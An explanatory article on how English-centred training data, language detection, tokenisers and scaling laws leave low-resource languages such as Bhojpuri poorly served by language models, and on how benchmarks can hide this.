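# English-centred language models and the evaluation of low-resource languages

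## Languages, training data and tests: the background

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT run on large models of this kind, and people use them to get advice, translate, study and write. The world has more than 7,000 living languages, but developers train and test these models mostly in English and a few other well-documented languages. Researchers call a model English-centric when English text, English-speaking users or their assumptions have shaped it, even if its output is in another language. Such a model may work badly in a language with little data, and the usual tests may not show this.

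### How developers build and score a model

Developers begin with pretraining, for which they gather a very large body of text (a corpus), much of it from the web. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there are often billions, to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole corpus. The model learns grammar and facts only through this training, and only so far as they help it predict tokens. A language that makes up a tiny share of the corpus therefore has correspondingly little influence on the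 result.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers, then collect ratings of competing answers and train it towards the kind that raters preferred. Gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment. This puts most languages at a disadvantage. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI company Cohere, points out that the datasets of example instructions are almost entirely in English.

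Developers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. In the simplest kind, each item is a question with four possible answers, and a program checks the model's choices against a key and reports the share it got right. Blind guessing would score about 25%. Free-form answers need a looser rule. A program may measure how far the wording overlaps with a reference answer, a person may grade it, or another language model, called an LLM judge, may do so. Test-makers who cover many languages often report an average over all of them, which can hide a very low score in one language. A model that scores 83% in nineteen languages and 25%, the guessing rate, in the twentieth still averages 80%.

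### Low-resource and high-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text, recorded speech or labelled data, however many people speak it. High-resource languages, such as English, Chinese and Spanish, have a lot of all three. Labelled data includes information, added by people, that a program should learn to produce, such as a translation of each sentence.

The most widely used scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, a 2020 study by Joshi, Santy and colleagues at Microsoft Research India. They sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six groups by the amount of unlabelled and labelled data available in each. They measured unlabelled data by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by counting entries in two large catalogues of language datasets. Each dataset counted as one unit whatever its size, because different tasks need very different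 amounts of data (millions of examples for translation, perhaps a hundred thousand for question answering).

| Level | Name | Example | State of the data in 2020 | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo | Virtually no text, labelled or not | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million |
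| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | about 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Korean | Much text, less labelled data than level 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English | Dominant online, with heavy public and private investment | 7 | 2.5 billion |

According to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), a thesis, most of the languages that researchers call low-resource are at levels 0 to 3, and Afrikaans is the only African language as high as level 3. The thesis also argues against using Wikipedia to measure how much text a language has. Article counts can be misleading. The edition in Waray, a Philippine language with about 3.6 million speakers, has more than 1.2 million articles, but a bot wrote most of them. The thesis instead measures text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

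*BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project for adding languages to existing models, proposes a newer scale, noting that the 2020 one predates the modern generation of models. It sorts languages by the number of words in a cleaned collection drawn from Common Crawl. Languages with up to 5 million words are "extreme-low-resource", those with up to 2 billion are "low", those with up to 100 billion are "mid", and the rest are "high". *BYOL* calls these boundaries indicative. The two scales measure different things, so a language's place on one does not determine its place on the other, and a claim about "low-resource languages" is hard to interpret without knowing which languages it covers.

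Neither scale measures how many people speak a language. Bhojpuri, at level 1, is spoken in northern India and Nepal. India's 2011 census counted 50,579,447 speakers in its *Abstract of Speakers' Strength of Languages and Mother Tongues*. In December 2026, the Bhojpuri Wikipedia had about 9,500 articles and 27 active users. The Estonian edition had about 263,000 articles, although Estonia has under 1.5 million people.

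Bhojpuri's situation is not unusual. Joshi and colleagues open their paper by comparing Dutch and Somali, which they say have 29 million and 18 million native speakers. Dutch had about 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while Somali had 5,500 articles and 2 datasets. In the slides for their talk, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity in the NLP world* (2020), they machine-translated an English sentence about a tiger moving across the grass into each language and back. The sentence came back intact from Dutch but returned from Somali as "Beans moved on grass".

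*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a much larger count, which covers the models listed for each language on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets. Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in model numbers (on logarithmic scales), and the fitted line implies that a language with ten times as many speakers has roughly twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin, with some 85 million speakers, had 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. These counts indicate how much attention each language has received, not how good its models are.

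Institutional backing seems to matter more. In the same count, the number of models falls much faster below about the 116th language. The languages above that point are nearly all official languages of states or international bodies, supported by schools, administrations and publishers. Peppin and colleagues likewise trace the gaps to economic incentives, past and present political oppression, and who has had access to computers. Bhojpuri fits this account fairly well. The Indian census classifies it under Hindi, and many of its speakers do their reading and writing in Hindi.

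### Language, knowledge and culture

Suppose a woman in a village types this question in Bhojpuri on a June evening: "The power is out again. How do I keep the milk from going bad before morning?" A useful reply depends on three separate abilities.

One is command of the language. The model has to understand the question as she spelled it and reply in Bhojpuri that she would find natural. A model with a weak command of Bhojpuri might misread a verb or lapse into Hindi, which is closely related, uses the same script and has far more text.

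A test in Bhojpuri can also measure whether a model can use its general knowledge in that language. For example, any current model will explain in English that bacteria multiply quickly in warm milk, that boiling kills most of them, and that cooling slows the rest. It may not give the same facts when asked in Bhojpuri.

The last is cultural competence, the ability to give answers that fit the knowledge, norms and circumstances of the people asking. "Put it in the refrigerator" is correct and fluent but useless to her because the power is out. So is a suggestion to drive to a shop for ice. A fitting reply might tell her to boil the milk now, stand the covered pot in cool water and boil it again at dawn, or to set it as curd overnight. This advice is simple, but giving it takes a sense of what her kitchen probably contains and what people there already do with milk.

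A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It can write graceful Bhojpuri and get the science wrong, or give sound advice in the wrong language. If the same woman writes in English, it can reply in perfect English and still fail on cultural competence, so better translation alone would not fix the refrigerator answer. There is also no single correct Bhojpuri answer, because a household in the city of Patna and one in a village with eight hours of electricity a day need different advice, and both may ask in the same words.

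### What a score measures

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. Papers on benchmarks usually call this "construct validity", where the construct is the abstract quality being measured, such as reasoning or intelligence. When validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading", according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. The review warns of poorly supported scientific claims, misdirected research, and policy that lacks solid evidence. A measure can be consistent without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy.

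Suppose a company translates a multiple-choice school science exam into Bhojpuri, its model scores 70%, and the company announces that the model "supports Bhojpuri". To answer an item correctly, the model has to read some Bhojpuri and retrieve a fact. It only picks a letter, so it never has to write a sentence of Bhojpuri, and the exam doesn't cover household matters. The score is decent evidence of how well the model answers exam questions in Bhojpuri, but very little evidence of how well it would answer everyday household questions, such as one about milk.

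A low score on the same exam would also be hard to interpret, because it could have several causes. The model may have misread the questions, lacked the facts, or failed to recall facts it had when asked in Bhojpuri, or the translator may have garbled the questions. Asking the same questions in English helps narrow down the cause. If the model answers them correctly in English, it has the facts, and the problem is the Bhojpuri wording or the model's handling of it.

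Where no test exists, researchers sometimes use a substitute, and its validity becomes a more pressing concern. Zamir and colleagues needed to rate translation systems for languages without test sets. They had each system translate English sentences into the language and back again, then measured how much of the original survived. This method is cheap, needs no speaker of the language, and catches gross failures. But the score depends on both translations. An error in translating back into English lowers the score even if the first translation was good, and a system that leaves difficult English words untranslated may recover them intact and score well. Zamir and colleagues rightly present the method as a proxy.

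### Who is affected, and why nobody may notice

In September 2026 a coalition of 60 organisations, formed to bring AI tools to people in their own languages, estimated that 3.4 billion people speak languages under-represented in current AI models (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The speakers at levels 0 to 3 of the 2020 scale also total 3.4 billion, which may be a coincidence. *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, gives 4 billion. Any such total depends on which languages one counts as handled well by models.

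The count also includes speakers who can use a model in another language. Many Bhojpuri speakers, for example, can turn to Hindi. In Malawi the fallback is much weaker. English is an official language there, but Zamir and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of the population speak it, and people use Chichewa and other local languages in daily life. People who speak only one language, or who cannot comfortably read and write the one they speak, are least able to work around a bad answer.

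Bad answers in low-resource languages can go unnoticed for a long time, most obviously because nobody has checked for them. Thousands of languages have no benchmark of any kind. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the coalition's joint statement, acknowledges that low-resource languages are under-represented in benchmarks as well as in data. Its signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so the point is harder to dismiss as a complaint from outside the industry.

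People use language models even in languages that the developers never chose to support. Models pick up some ability in these languages because web text that developers take to be in one language usually contains scraps of others. Peppin and colleagues observe that developers do not usually list which languages a model supports. They give the example of the French company Mistral, which claimed support for only a handful of languages while users of many others relied on its models. Developers have little reason to test a model in a language they have not claimed to support.

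Where developers do publish long lists of languages, the lists can overstate how well their systems work. The Center for Global Development contrasts Meta's claim that its speech recognition covers 1,600 languages with many reports of mistranslated farming and medical advice. Those reports are anecdotes and give no failure rate. Still, a language can be listed without anyone having shown that a farmer could rely on the output.

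User feedback, which ordinarily helps correct a product, is weak here too. Engineers who cannot read Bhojpuri cannot see that a reply is wrong, and a person who asks for advice is often in no position to judge it. Some users will switch to a bigger language or give up, and neither leaves a record that looks like an error. The Gates Foundation has warned of such a case, as Pollard (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. A pregnant woman in Malawi says that her water has broken, and a model translates this into English as having "thrown away water". This is a warning and not a recorded incident, but the difficulty is real, because a nurse who knows only English would see a grammatical sentence about water and could not tell from it that the woman is in labour.

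## How little text most languages have online, and how it is cut into tokens

Most of the text in a pretraining corpus comes from web crawls, and many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawler is a program that downloads pages from a list of known addresses, called seeds, then follows their links to other pages. Sites in small languages often have few links from other sites, so crawlers easily miss them.

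Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of 30 languages, list each language's share of the pages in the March 2026 crawl beside its number of speakers. Some of their figures are these:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% |
| German | 135 | 5.98% |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% |
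| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |

Czech has about 500 times as many pages per speaker as Kinyarwanda. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's tiny share to the Philippine web being mostly in English. Overall, languages' shares changed little over the following months. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) puts English at 40.58% of the July crawl, Persian at 0.70% and Arabic at 0.65%.

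These shares depend on an automatic language detector, and the one Common Crawl uses can identify only 160 languages, according to Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation. It probably also undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. In October 2026 Data Science for Social Impact, a laboratory at the University of Pretoria, reported in *AfirkaLLM Part 1* that 0.057% of the archive's pages are in an African language. The true share must be somewhat higher, because the detector recognises only 28 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, and nobody can find pages in the others by their language labels.

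### Sorting pages by language

Corpus builders usually run their own language detector, which compares short runs of letters on a page with sample text in each language and returns a label and a confidence score. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), an open corpus covering over 1,000 languages, used a detector called GlotLID because it has labels for 1,880. For most of the smaller languages, however, detector makers have only religious sample text, so a detector built on Bible text may not recognise the same language in a forum post.

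*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested language detectors on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled by people who speak them. Detectors were scored by F1, which combines the share of a language's lines that the detector finds with the share of its labels for that language that are correct (100 is perfect). GlotLID scored 94.2 on clean, professionally translated text and 60.4 on the web text. These scores count languages for which GlotLID has no label as zero; without those languages, the scores were 96.5 and 68.6. The two tests cover different languages, so the web's messiness may not explain the whole drop. The web scores may also be too high, because the team used existing detectors to find candidate pages and so left out any page that all of them missed. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, did worse than GlotLID on African languages from six pooled test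 sets, scoring 66.6 against 90.6.

Language detection errors can remove text from a small language's corpus or add text in other languages to it. A Hausa page labelled as Arabic, for example, is left out of the Hausa corpus. Wrongly added pages can do more damage, because English is so much larger. English has 41% of the pages in the crawl, so if a detector mistook one English page in 10,000 for Kinyarwanda, the false Kinyarwanda pages would make up 0.0041% of the crawl. That is more than the 0.003% now labelled as Kinyarwanda.

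Hand checks of finished corpora give results that range from good to very bad. For *HPLT 3.0*, an open corpus of some 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had fluent speakers inspect samples in 23 of the languages. The share of documents in the wrong language was at most 1% for English, 4–11% for Yoruba, 19–31% for Asturian and 66–75% for Bosnian (95% confidence intervals). Most of the "Bosnian" was Serbian, which is so close to Bosnian that the harm is debatable. The stray text in Asturian was often Spanish, and a model trained on it may well slip into Spanish.

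### Filters, duplicates and sampling

Builders next discard pages whose language the detector identified with low confidence. Some older corpora used the same cut-off, such as 0.7, for every language. Penedo and colleagues tested cut-offs by training small models on the text that each one kept. The best cut-off for Swahili was around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the text labelled as Swahili. They set each language's cut-off at its median confidence minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

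Quality filters then remove pages that look like junk, using rules such as the average length of words or the share of lines that end in punctuation. A rule tuned on English can throw out good text in a language with different punctuation or longer words. Adapting the rules requires software that splits text into words. Many languages have no such software, so Penedo and colleagues used the splitter for the closest related language.

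Removing duplicates mostly helps, since it stops a model from training on the same page hundreds of times. Oepen and colleagues removed near-copies across all their crawls for nearly every language, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, to save computation. As a result, more of the English repeats remained. This may partly explain why English makes up 55% of the tokens in their corpus but only about 41% of the pages in Common Crawl, though token and page shares are different measures.

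The last step is deciding how often the training software draws on each language. If it draws in proportion to size, small languages make up almost none of the training text. A common remedy is to make each language's share proportional to n^α, where n is its number of tokens and α is between 0 and 1. *HPLT 3.0* has about 16 trillion tokens of English and 3.2 billion of Basque, a ratio of 5,000 to 1. With α at 0.5, the ratio in the training mix falls to about 71 to 1. In a run of 1 trillion tokens on these two languages alone, Basque would go from 0.2 billion tokens to about 14 billion. That would require going through the whole Basque collection more than four times, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text.

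When a language has a lot of text online, developers can also select the better documents for training. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers kept only the best-rated 10% or 33% of documents in 20 high-resource languages and sampled at random in all the others.

### What the surviving text is like

Web datasets for small languages often draw on very few kinds of site. In *HPLT 3.0*, Bible sites supply more than half of the documents in up to 25 languages, many of them African. Wikipedia supplies at least a quarter of the documents in seven languages, down from more than 20 languages in the previous release, which contained many repeated copies. Relying heavily on Wikipedia is risky when a language's edition is poor, as with the Waray edition, which was mostly written by a bot. Its articles may be grammatical, but a million articles built from a few templates contain little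 of the language's variety.

State media are another large source of text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that they account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 6.8% of the Khmer. For Chinese the figure is 0.2%, because there is so much other Chinese text.

Machine translation is harder to measure. A site owner can publish a page in dozens of languages at almost no cost, and a model trained on those pages learns the translation mistakes as if they were normal usage. The inspectors of *HPLT 3.0* counted "very obvious machine translation" as unnatural text, along with keyword lists and boilerplate. Unnatural text made up 0–5% of the Yoruba sample, 1–6% of the Hindi and 24–30% of the Czech. These figures are rough, since one Czech inspector marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked 1%. Inspectors would also miss fluent machine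 translation. Oepen and colleagues also machine-translate good English documents to make extra training text for under-represented languages. This adds more text, but it covers the same subjects as the English pages.

Pages written by language models are a newer source of doubtful text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that between January 2025 and August 2026 the share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text grew 6 percentage points a year faster among English-only pages than among pages in other languages. The detection software works unevenly across languages, so the estimate does not show how fast such text is spreading in any particular small language.

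### Enlarging the supply

The Pretoria laboratory's project, AfirkaLLM, aimed to get more African text into the Common Crawl archive. It recruited 85 people in 19 countries, who compiled 700 seed addresses in 34 languages. The late-2025 crawl then collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains, and the number of African-language pages rose by 343,000. Setswana pages rose by 279% and Luganda pages by 160%. These are big gains from a short list of addresses, though the new African-language pages equal only about 1.2% of the pages collected.

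The team shortlisted 892,000 pages and kept the 109,062 on which two detectors agreed. This rule keeps the corpus clean, but it must also discard genuine text in languages that either detector handles badly. The team added documents from existing open collections, removed exact copies and documents that were too short, and ended with 16.5 million documents, or 18.6 billion tokens, in 256 languages. The English part of *HPLT 3.0* is about 860 times as large as this corpus.

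The African collection is itself very uneven. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of it, while 173 languages have under a million tokens each, the equivalent of a few novels. Of those, 86 have under 10,000 tokens each, which is less than a long magazine article.

### Languages that people mostly speak

Peppin and colleagues estimate that about 1,500 of the world's 7,000 languages have easily available data. Many of the others have little or no written tradition, so there is little text for a crawler to collect. Their speakers pass on history, farming knowledge and remedies orally. Even when a language has a writing system, its speakers may use another language for school and official business, as many Bhojpuri speakers do.

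Recordings could fill some of the gap, since people broadcast and send voice messages in languages they seldom write. But turning speech into text at scale takes speech recognition, which developers train on transcribed recordings, which such languages lack. In *African cultures and languages deserve to be digitised*, an opinion piece from a consultancy, Chukura (2026) observes that Google offers translation in over 60 African languages but no dictation in many of them, although they are mainly spoken. She also asked Anthropic's Claude for the history of her own people, the Shilluk of South Sudan, and got a few short paragraphs. One person's trial proves little, but one would expect thin answers where elders hold most of the history and little of it is written down.

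### How a tokeniser cuts up text

Once the corpus is ready, software called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Developers build the tokeniser from a sample of text. The usual method starts with single bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. It joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches perhaps 200,000 tokens. Common English words become single tokens because they occur often in the sample, while words from languages that are rare in it stay in pieces.

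Take the sentence "The milk is hot", which in Bhojpuri is दूध गरम बा. A computer stores each English letter as one byte, but each Devanagari letter or vowel sign as three. The Bhojpuri sentence has eight letters and signs and two spaces, which makes 26 bytes. The number of tokens depends on what the vocabulary contains:

| Sentence | Longest pieces in the vocabulary | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The milk is hot | Whole words | 4 |
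| दूध गरम बा | Whole words | 3 |
| दूध गरम बा | Single letters and vowel signs | 10 |
| दूध गरम बा | Single bytes | 26 |

Depending on the length of the pieces it is cut into, the Bhojpuri sentence can take fewer tokens than the English one or more than six times as many. Real tokenisers mix pieces of all these lengths.

Some tokenisers have a design fault that more text cannot fix. They split text into word-like chunks before building tokens, and no token can span two chunks. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) traces high token counts in scripts such as Devanagari to splitting rules that do not treat vowel signs as letters. Such a rule splits दूध and बा at their vowel signs, so the two words together always take at least five tokens. The fault looks like a shortage of data, so a team with a small budget may spend it on text that cannot help.

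### What extra tokens cost

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token. Models write their answers one token at a time and can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called the context window. If a language needs twice as many tokens for the same text, people using it pay twice as much, wait twice as long for an answer, and can fit half as much into the window.

In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) counted tokens for 120 short pieces of programming tuition in six languages. The table gives their token ratios relative to English for GPT-4o's tokeniser, which GPT-5 also uses. It also shows what these ratios mean for a text that costs $1 to process in English, a reply that takes 10 seconds in English, and a context window of 128,000 tokens. The last column gives the ratios for the tokeniser of Qwen2.5, an open model that people can run on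 their own machines.

| Language | Tokens per English token | Price | Time | Window, in English tokens | Ratio on Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $1.00 | 10 s | 128,000 | 1.00 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | $1.56 | 16 s | 82,000 | 4.50 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | $1.72 | 17 s | 74,000 | 4.86 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | $2.09 | 21 s | 61,000 | 6.55 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | $2.37 | 24 s | 54,000 | 3.18 |

Yoruba does worst on GPT-4o's tokeniser even though it uses the Latin alphabet, perhaps because of its many accents and underdots. Speakers checked only the Bengali and Hindi translations, so the Tamil and Yoruba figures are less certain. The ratios may also be lower than they would be for ordinary prose, because the texts keep programming terms in English. In the Bengali items written mostly in Bengali script, the ratio ranged from 1.79 to 2.11, depending on text length.

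A larger survey, *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026), covers 20 African languages. On GPT-5's tokeniser, it reports tokens-per-word ratios of 1.35 for Hausa, 1.85 for Yoruba, 7.36 for Amharic and 8.92 for N'Ko, a West African script. Comparing tokens per word rather than per sentence exaggerates the gap for languages that need fewer words than English to express the same thing, such as Amharic, which attaches "the" and many prepositions to the noun.

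That flaw cancels out when one compares tokenisers on the same language, so the survey is most useful for such comparisons. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to about 200,000 and trained on far more multilingual text. The average ratio for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24. Amharic's ratio on Google's Gemma 4 is 2.47. Much of the penalty therefore comes from design choices that developers can change but users of an existing model cannot.

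The largest gaps in token counts between languages used to be wider. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) credits two studies from 2023 with establishing the problem. Petrov and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed varied by a factor of 2 to 15 between languages, and Ahia and colleagues found that the price of the same content could differ tenfold. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokeniser used by GPT-2 and GPT-3.

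A high token count does not by itself mean poor answers. Somide compared the token ratios of 15 African languages with GPT-4o's average accuracy on three tests and found almost no correlation (0.04). Amharic, with by far the highest ratio, scored 59.3%, while Wolof, with a ratio of only 1.52, scored 37.0%. Fifteen languages are too few to rule out a modest effect. Somide argues that accuracy depends mainly on how much text in a language the training data contained, and that it contained very little Wolof.

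## What training makes of unequal data

When a language has little text, developers can train on the same text several times or add text in other languages. Both help up to a point, and developers can estimate how much with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training text. Loss is the average of the penalty −log p over text the model did not train on, so a lower loss means better predictions.

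Most published scaling laws were fitted to English. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) fits one to many languages. The study used 774 training runs on a corpus drawn from Common Crawl, which covers over 400 languages, and measured loss in 48 of them. The models ranged from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

### Model size and amount of text

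The law adds up three sources of loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

L is the loss in one language, the target. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, where N is its number of parameters. The third is the loss from having too little text, where D_eff is the effective amount of training text in tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model or the text grows. (This α is unrelated to the sampling exponent of the previous section.)

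Longpre and colleagues give fitted constants for models each trained on a single language. The last two columns below apply these constants to a 2-billion-parameter model trained once on all the corpus's text in its language.

| Language | Distinct tokens | E | A | B | α and β | Loss from model size | Loss from lack of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.67 | 483 | 3,828 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
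| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.52 | 416 | 3,072 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.00 | 62 | 247 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.21 |

In English, the model's limited size adds more to the loss than the lack of text does, but in Swahili the lack of text adds five times as much as the model's size. Doubling the model would lower the Swahili loss by about 0.04, while doubling the text would lower it by about 0.20. These figures are rough, because the published constants are rounded and the English row applies the law well beyond the range of the actual runs. The E of zero for Swahili cannot be right, since no model could predict every word. It probably means that the Swahili runs never came near the lowest achievable loss.

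For a model trained on one language, D_eff depends only on the text in that language. For a multilingual model it is a weighted sum:

D_eff = S(D_t) + τ₁S(D₁) + τ₂S(D₂) + τ₃S(D₃) + τ_other·S(D_other)

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language. D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the tokens in three selected "transfer" languages, and D_other is all the remaining text. S is a discount for repeated text. Each weight τ expresses how much a token of other text is worth compared with a token of the target language, which has a weight of 1. Suppose a model trains on 1 billion tokens of Catalan, 10 billion of Spanish with a weight of 0.1, and 50 billion of other text with a weight of 0.01. If nothing repeats, D_eff for Catalan is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 billion tokens. (The weights here are invented.)

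Longpre and colleagues tested the law on language mixes they had not used to fit it. The full law had an R² of 0.82, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. A version that lumped all the other languages together scored 0.66, so it matters which other languages are in the mix as well as how much text they add.

### Repeated text

Let U be the number of distinct tokens available in a language, and D the number that the model trains on, counting repeats. On the first pass every token counts in full, so S = D. After that,

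S = U[1 + (1 − exp(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

D/U is the number of passes through the text, so D/U − 1 is the number of extra passes, and λ sets how quickly extra passes lose their value. Longpre and colleagues do not publish a fitted λ, so this example uses 0.5. With ten passes, nine are extra, and λ(D/U − 1) is 0.5 × 9, or 4.5. The fraction is then (1 − exp(−4.5))/0.5, or about 1.98. This makes S about 2.98U, so ten passes are worth about three times the original text.

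| Passes | Worth, as a multiple of the distinct text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 3.00 |

S never exceeds U(1 + 1/λ), which is 3U here, however many passes the model makes. A smaller λ raises this limit, to 11U at 0.1. With λ at 0.5, ten passes over the Swahili text would reduce the part of the loss due to limited text from 1.21 to 0.91. Ten times as much Swahili text, with no repetition, would reduce it to 0.66.

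Most languages reach heavy repetition early in training. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 68.7 billion tokens in 200 languages. The run was very short by current standards, but it still went through the available text more than four times in 137 of the languages. When they predicted the model's losses with a formula that ignored repetition, those 137 languages produced 95% of the squared error. Adding a discount for repeated text, of the same form as in *ATLAS*, cut the typical error from 0.32 to 0.17.

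### Help and interference between languages

Cross-lingual transfer is the effect that training on one language has on a model's performance in another. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of a target language and noted its loss. They trained a second model on equal parts of the target language and another, the source language, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The score is 2 minus the ratio of the second count to the first. If the two-language model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, the source text made no difference and the score is 0. The score is +0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

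The main chart in *ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), a summary on Google's research site, covers 30 languages. English is among the five best sources for 19 targets, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. Longpre and Ebrahimi suggest that English, French and Spanish help widely because their web text is plentiful, varied and good, but that would not explain Hebrew's result. Many of the other results are unsurprising, such as Swedish helping Norwegian and Indonesian helping Malay.

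Sharing a script or a language family improves the score, and script matters more. Pairs with the same script average −0.23, and pairs with different scripts average −0.39. Both averages are negative, so adding a second language usually slows learning of the target. These scores mean that the two-language model needs about 12% more target text when the scripts match and 20% more when they differ. A language can therefore be among the five best sources for a target and still not help it. Across all pairs, how much language A helps B is almost unrelated to how much B helps A (the correlation is −0.11), although close relatives such as French and Spanish tend to help each other about equally.

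Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language in the study, which would be bad for low-resource languages, but the evidence is indirect. Longpre and colleagues measured scores directly only among ten languages, all with medium or large amounts of text. They estimated the rest by training a multilingual model further on one language at a time, recording how its loss changed in the others, and converting those changes into scores with a statistical model. The conversion worked well among the ten (R² of 0.85), but nobody has checked it on languages like Pashto. Larger models also showed less interference than smaller ones.

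An earlier, simpler law of transfer, proposed by He, Benhaim and colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, assumes that the loss for a language family depends only on that family's share of the training text. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a clear exception in *ShapleyLaw*. They trained two models of the same size on the same amount of text, half of it Chinese. The rest was almost all Spanish for one model and almost all Japanese for the other. The three languages belong to different families, but the model with more Japanese had a much lower loss in Chinese, probably because Chinese and Japanese share so much vocabulary.

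Cao and colleagues also tested whether scaling laws help in choosing a training mix. They used several methods to set the shares of ten languages, trained a 243-million-parameter model on each mix, and added up the ten losses. The total was 24.11 for their own method and 24.44 for equal shares. The mix chosen with *ATLAS*, which gave English only 1.5% of the text, totalled 25.35, barely better than the 25.49 for Common Crawl's own proportions. Cao and colleagues trained only one small model per mix and had adapted *ATLAS* to the task themselves. Still, a law that predicts losses well overall can be a poor guide to what to train on.

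For *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, loss in the other languages held steady until English reached about 40%, then rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, English could make up 60% of the text without harming the other languages. The harm seems to come from English displacing other text rather than from including English at all.

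They also compared English with Russian as the main high-resource language in a mix of Slavic languages. The two worked about equally well until the main language made up more than half of the text, after which Russian was slightly better. Using both gave the lowest loss. Text in a closely related language seems to matter most when a language has very little text of its own.

### The curse of multilinguality

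The "curse of multilinguality" is the tendency of a model of fixed size to get worse in each language as developers add more languages. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) gives the usual explanation that languages share many of a model's parameters but each also needs some of its own, so a model with enough languages runs out of parameters. The effect is strongest in small models, which become somewhat less accurate in high-resource languages and can get no benefit from transfer in low-resource ones.

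Longpre and colleagues measured the curse by training models on mixes of up to 50 languages, with an equal share of text for each. They added K, the number of languages, to the law:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D_t^β

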